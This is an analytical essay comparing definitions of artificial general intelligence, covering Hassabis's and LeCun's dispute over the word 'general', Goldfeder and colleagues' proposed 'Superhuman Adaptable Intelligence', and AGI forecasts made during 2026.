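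Hassabis's definition relies on Turing-completeness, which has no degrees. A person with endless paper, a 1980s home computer with endless disks and a transformer with an endless context window all have it equally. The definition therefore cannot support his statement, quoted by The Decoder, that brains are "extremely general", because "extremely" implies that some systems are more general than others. To defend that word, he would need to compare how many tasks different systems can learn given the time, memory and data they actually have, and LeCun's point about efficiency is relevant to that comparison.

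## What "general" means in definitions of AGI

Anyone comparing how many tasks two systems can learn must first decide which tasks count. Most definitions of AGI count the tasks people can do, which is why LeCun objects to the word "general".

LeCun set out his alternative in February 2026 with Goldfeder and other colleagues. They think people confuse two ideas when they call humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that humans as a group can master almost anything, because one person becomes a surgeon and another a plumber. Goldfeder and colleagues call both ideas circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general. They put less emphasis on the fact that a definition based on a typical adult sets a much lower standard than one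 based on the best that any human has achieved.

### Doing or learning, and which tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do the required tasks or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by the range of tasks, which can be all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with every human cognitive ability. "And I mean all," he said at Davos, including the creativity of the most admired artists and scientists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). This definition concerns what a system can do, whereas his December post used "general" to describe what an architecture could learn. A newborn baby's brain is general in the December sense, but the baby has hardly any of the abilities that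 Hassabis requires of an AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, sets the lower standard of matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten broad abilities and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such work includes physical jobs, which Hassabis's word "cognitive" seems to leave out.

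In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for what was built into it, how much experience it received and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

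| Definition | Do or learn? | Tasks that count | Failure named by Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Do | All human cognitive tasks | Not consistent |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Do | Cognitive tasks of a well-educated adult | Not consistent |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Most economically valuable work | Not assessable; elsewhere, not consistent |
| Chollet | Learn | A chosen range, with human-like intelligence as the reference | Not consistent |
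| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Do | All computable environments | Not feasible |

### Three criteria and their verdicts

Definitions fail in the table when they don't meet one of three criteria. A goal must be feasible, meaning that someone could reach it at least in theory. It must be internally consistent, so a definition that claims generality has to describe something general "in a meaningful way". And it must be assessable, with a clear measure of progress.

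The first two criteria rule out almost any definition of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the goal as infeasible for any finite system if "general" covers every computable task, and reject the word as inaccurate if it covers fewer. A definition could meet both criteria only by naming a range of tasks that excludes some but is still wide enough to count as general, and they never say how wide that would be. Six of the seven entries in their table fail on one of these two grounds. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on how they understand the word "general", and are weak evidence that the goals themselves are bad.

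Some of Goldfeder and colleagues' verdicts are also doubtful. Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of tasks at or above human level. Goldfeder and colleagues call this infeasible with finite resources, but a wide range of tasks can be finite. Their table also includes OpenAI's definition twice, once under OpenAI's name and once under Morris's, with a different failure each time. They name only one failure per entry, so both could be real, but the repetition suggests some haste.

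Goldfeder and colleagues argue that anyone who defines AGI by performance has to keep adding tests, because people can always think of another task. OpenAI's charter is open to this complaint because it refers to "most" work without saying how to count it. Hendrycks and colleagues largely avoid the problem by fixing ten abilities in advance, although a critic could ask why they chose those ten.

### Does generality require universality?

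Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks took the opposite side in *Nature* the same month. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they argued that it does and that a general intelligence doesn't have to be universal.

Ordinary usage supports definitions of AGI in which "general" means broad rather than universal. A general practitioner cannot treat every illness, and a general-purpose computer cannot solve every problem. Each is called general by contrast with something narrower, such as a heart surgeon or a pocket calculator. People can be general in the same way, by comparison with a chess engine, even if they can compute only a negligible share of all possible functions.

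Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about semantics. They reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that a false belief in human generality leads researchers to aim too low, at copying people. Their worry about the goal is fair, because no human can do some useful tasks, and a machine gets no credit for those tasks under a definition limited to human abilities. But a researcher could add them to the definition without deciding whether people are general.

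The comparison with narrower systems also has a weakness, because it sets no threshold. A general practitioner has a recognised qualification, but nobody has agreed how many tasks, or which ones, a machine must perform to qualify as AGI. Even if Chen and his co-authors are right that universality is unnecessary, they still face the question of how much generality is enough.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

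Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They admit that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they drop the word "general" and reject his view that researchers should use human intelligence as the benchmark.

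Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialisation partly on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which made dramatic gains because its designers built it for that one problem. Training one model on unrelated tasks can also make it worse at each of them, an effect called negative transfer. The researchers conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, but they allow an exception for a system that sends each task to a specialised part inside it. A single machine could then do both jobs superbly and still support their case, so it is hard to say what result would count against it.

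SAI does fairly well on feasibility, because a system that only has to learn each task when someone needs it can concentrate its resources instead of being good at everything at once. The word "exceed" causes a small problem, because performance on some human tasks has a ceiling. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so a machine can play it faster but not better.

SAI is consistent mainly because its name doesn't include the word "general". Its definition still refers to people twice, to list the tasks and to set the standard for each. It also requires a system that can learn any human task, and many people would call such a system general. SAI resembles the generality that Hassabis described in December, the capacity of a design to learn, but it covers fewer tasks and requires speed. In this respect, LeCun's replacement for AGI is closer to Hassabis's post than Hassabis's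 own definition of AGI is.

The measure is the weakest part. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the extra tasks to those with "utility", but they leave utility undefined and say that the choice of definition hardly affects their argument. The choice does affect the measure, because the ranking of two systems can depend on how much each task counts. Suppose one system needs 1,000 hours to learn to fold laundry and 10 hours to learn to predict protein structures, while another needs 100 hours for each. If the tasks count equally, the first system takes 505 hours on average and the second takes 100, so the second adapts faster. If protein prediction gets 95% of the weight, the first system's average falls to 59.5 hours, and it adapts faster than the second.

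How fast a system learns also depends on what it knew beforehand. A model that has trained on millions of protein structures will appear to learn the task almost at once. Chollet's definition corrects for prior knowledge and experience, but SAI's measure, as stated, does not.

### The AI of late 2026

By late 2026, AI had proved famous mathematical conjectures, while household robots lagged far behind. In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams but that robots struggle with many chores that ten-year-olds can do without training, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

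Whether this mixture of abilities amounts to AGI depends on the definition. In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote the paper on no free lunch and Kolmogorov complexity with Goldblum, argued that AGI had arrived. His test was whether a system could solve most problems that can be solved on paper. The test gives great weight to mathematical proofs and excludes physical tasks such as doing laundry.

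LeCun answered Wilson that the G in AGI "is nonsense", objecting to the label without addressing Wilson's factual claim. He has since accepted part of that claim. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean report from the Seoul event, 박 (2026) quotes him as saying that today's AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions cover many of the problems that people solve on paper.

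Proving a famous conjecture adds little under the definition of Hendrycks and his co-authors. A well-educated adult couldn't do it, so the machine is far above the standard in mathematics, but that extra ability can't make up for a poor memory. The robots matter more under OpenAI's charter, because cleaning, cooking and building are economically valuable work. SAI is stricter still, because a system that can't learn a child's chores fails it even if it can prove many theorems.

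Some industry leaders have been less strict. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports that when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that humanity had entered the age of AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that he thought AGI was here now, but added that the chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like Nvidia on their own was zero. Constantin reports that Shane Legg, by contrast, told the Financial Times that month that it was premature to declare AGI.

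Hassabis also thinks AGI has not arrived yet. In September he became one of three directors of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. According to Constantin, its launch essay defines AGI much as Hassabis does, and states that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but that the gaps should close soon. Housework is a borderline case under this definition. Goldfeder and colleagues read "cognitive" as excluding physical skills such as walking, but making coffee in a stranger's kitchen takes both thought and physical skill.

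### Hassabis's Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed a test for the hardest part of his definition, original scientific thought. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as suggesting training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein derived in 1915. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives the same dates.

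程 describes another version, with a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. Each date fits its own target, so Hassabis may have used both, but his quoted words support 1911. The later date makes the test easier in one respect, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and predicted that gravity bends light, so a system would start with some of the main ideas. It would still have to work out that matter curves space and time, and find the equations that describe how.

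Almost no human could pass either version. Hassabis uses the second idea of human generality, based on what the species has achieved, and sets the standard by one of its most exceptional members. He and Wilson can therefore assess the same machines in the same year and disagree about AGI, even if they agree on what the machines can do.

The test measures depth better than breadth. Asia Business Daily quotes Hassabis as saying that a system that passed "would be AGI", but that doesn't follow from his own definition, because such a system might be brilliant at physics and poor at much else. Passing would remove one of the strongest reasons for saying that a machine falls short of human ability, but its other abilities would still need separate tests.

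### Language models and forecasts

Hassabis and LeCun agreed at Davos that the language models of the time would not reach human level unaided, and that agreement does not depend on the word "general". Kahn reports that Hassabis thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary and listed what was missing: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. LeCun said that LLMs had succeeded "because language is easy". He said nobody has a domestic robot because LLMs fail to deal with the real world.

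LeCun still considers LLMs a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said in July 2026 that they handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. He has also said that intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training, a view that The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* traces to a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget. By that standard, a long list of skills is not evidence of intelligence, so he can admit that AI proves theorems and still be unimpressed.

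Their forecasts have diverged. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, according to Kahn. By October he expected it within two to three years, which Kanchwala puts at roughly 2028 or 2029. Accounts of his earlier forecasts vary. The newspaper profile Kanchwala draws on gives three to five years for early 2026, but his timeline has shortened in every account. His forecasts are for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

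In his most recent forecast, from April 2026, LeCun gave no date for when AI would reach human intelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path towards it, without having reached it. He expected the work to be harder than people think, as it has been throughout the 70-year history of AI.

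Hassabis's forecast of 2029 and LeCun's of some time after 2031 differ partly because the two men are forecasting machines with different abilities. Both could be right if a machine appeared in 2029 that could do everything Hassabis calls cognitive but could not learn to clear a table. The two men also disagree about how soon machines will have some of the same abilities. Hassabis's list includes planning and learning from a few examples, and LeCun doubts that anyone will have built a machine that does these as well as people by 2031. If someone does, and the machine can also learn a ten-year-old's chores, LeCun's forecast will have been wrong under any definition of "general".
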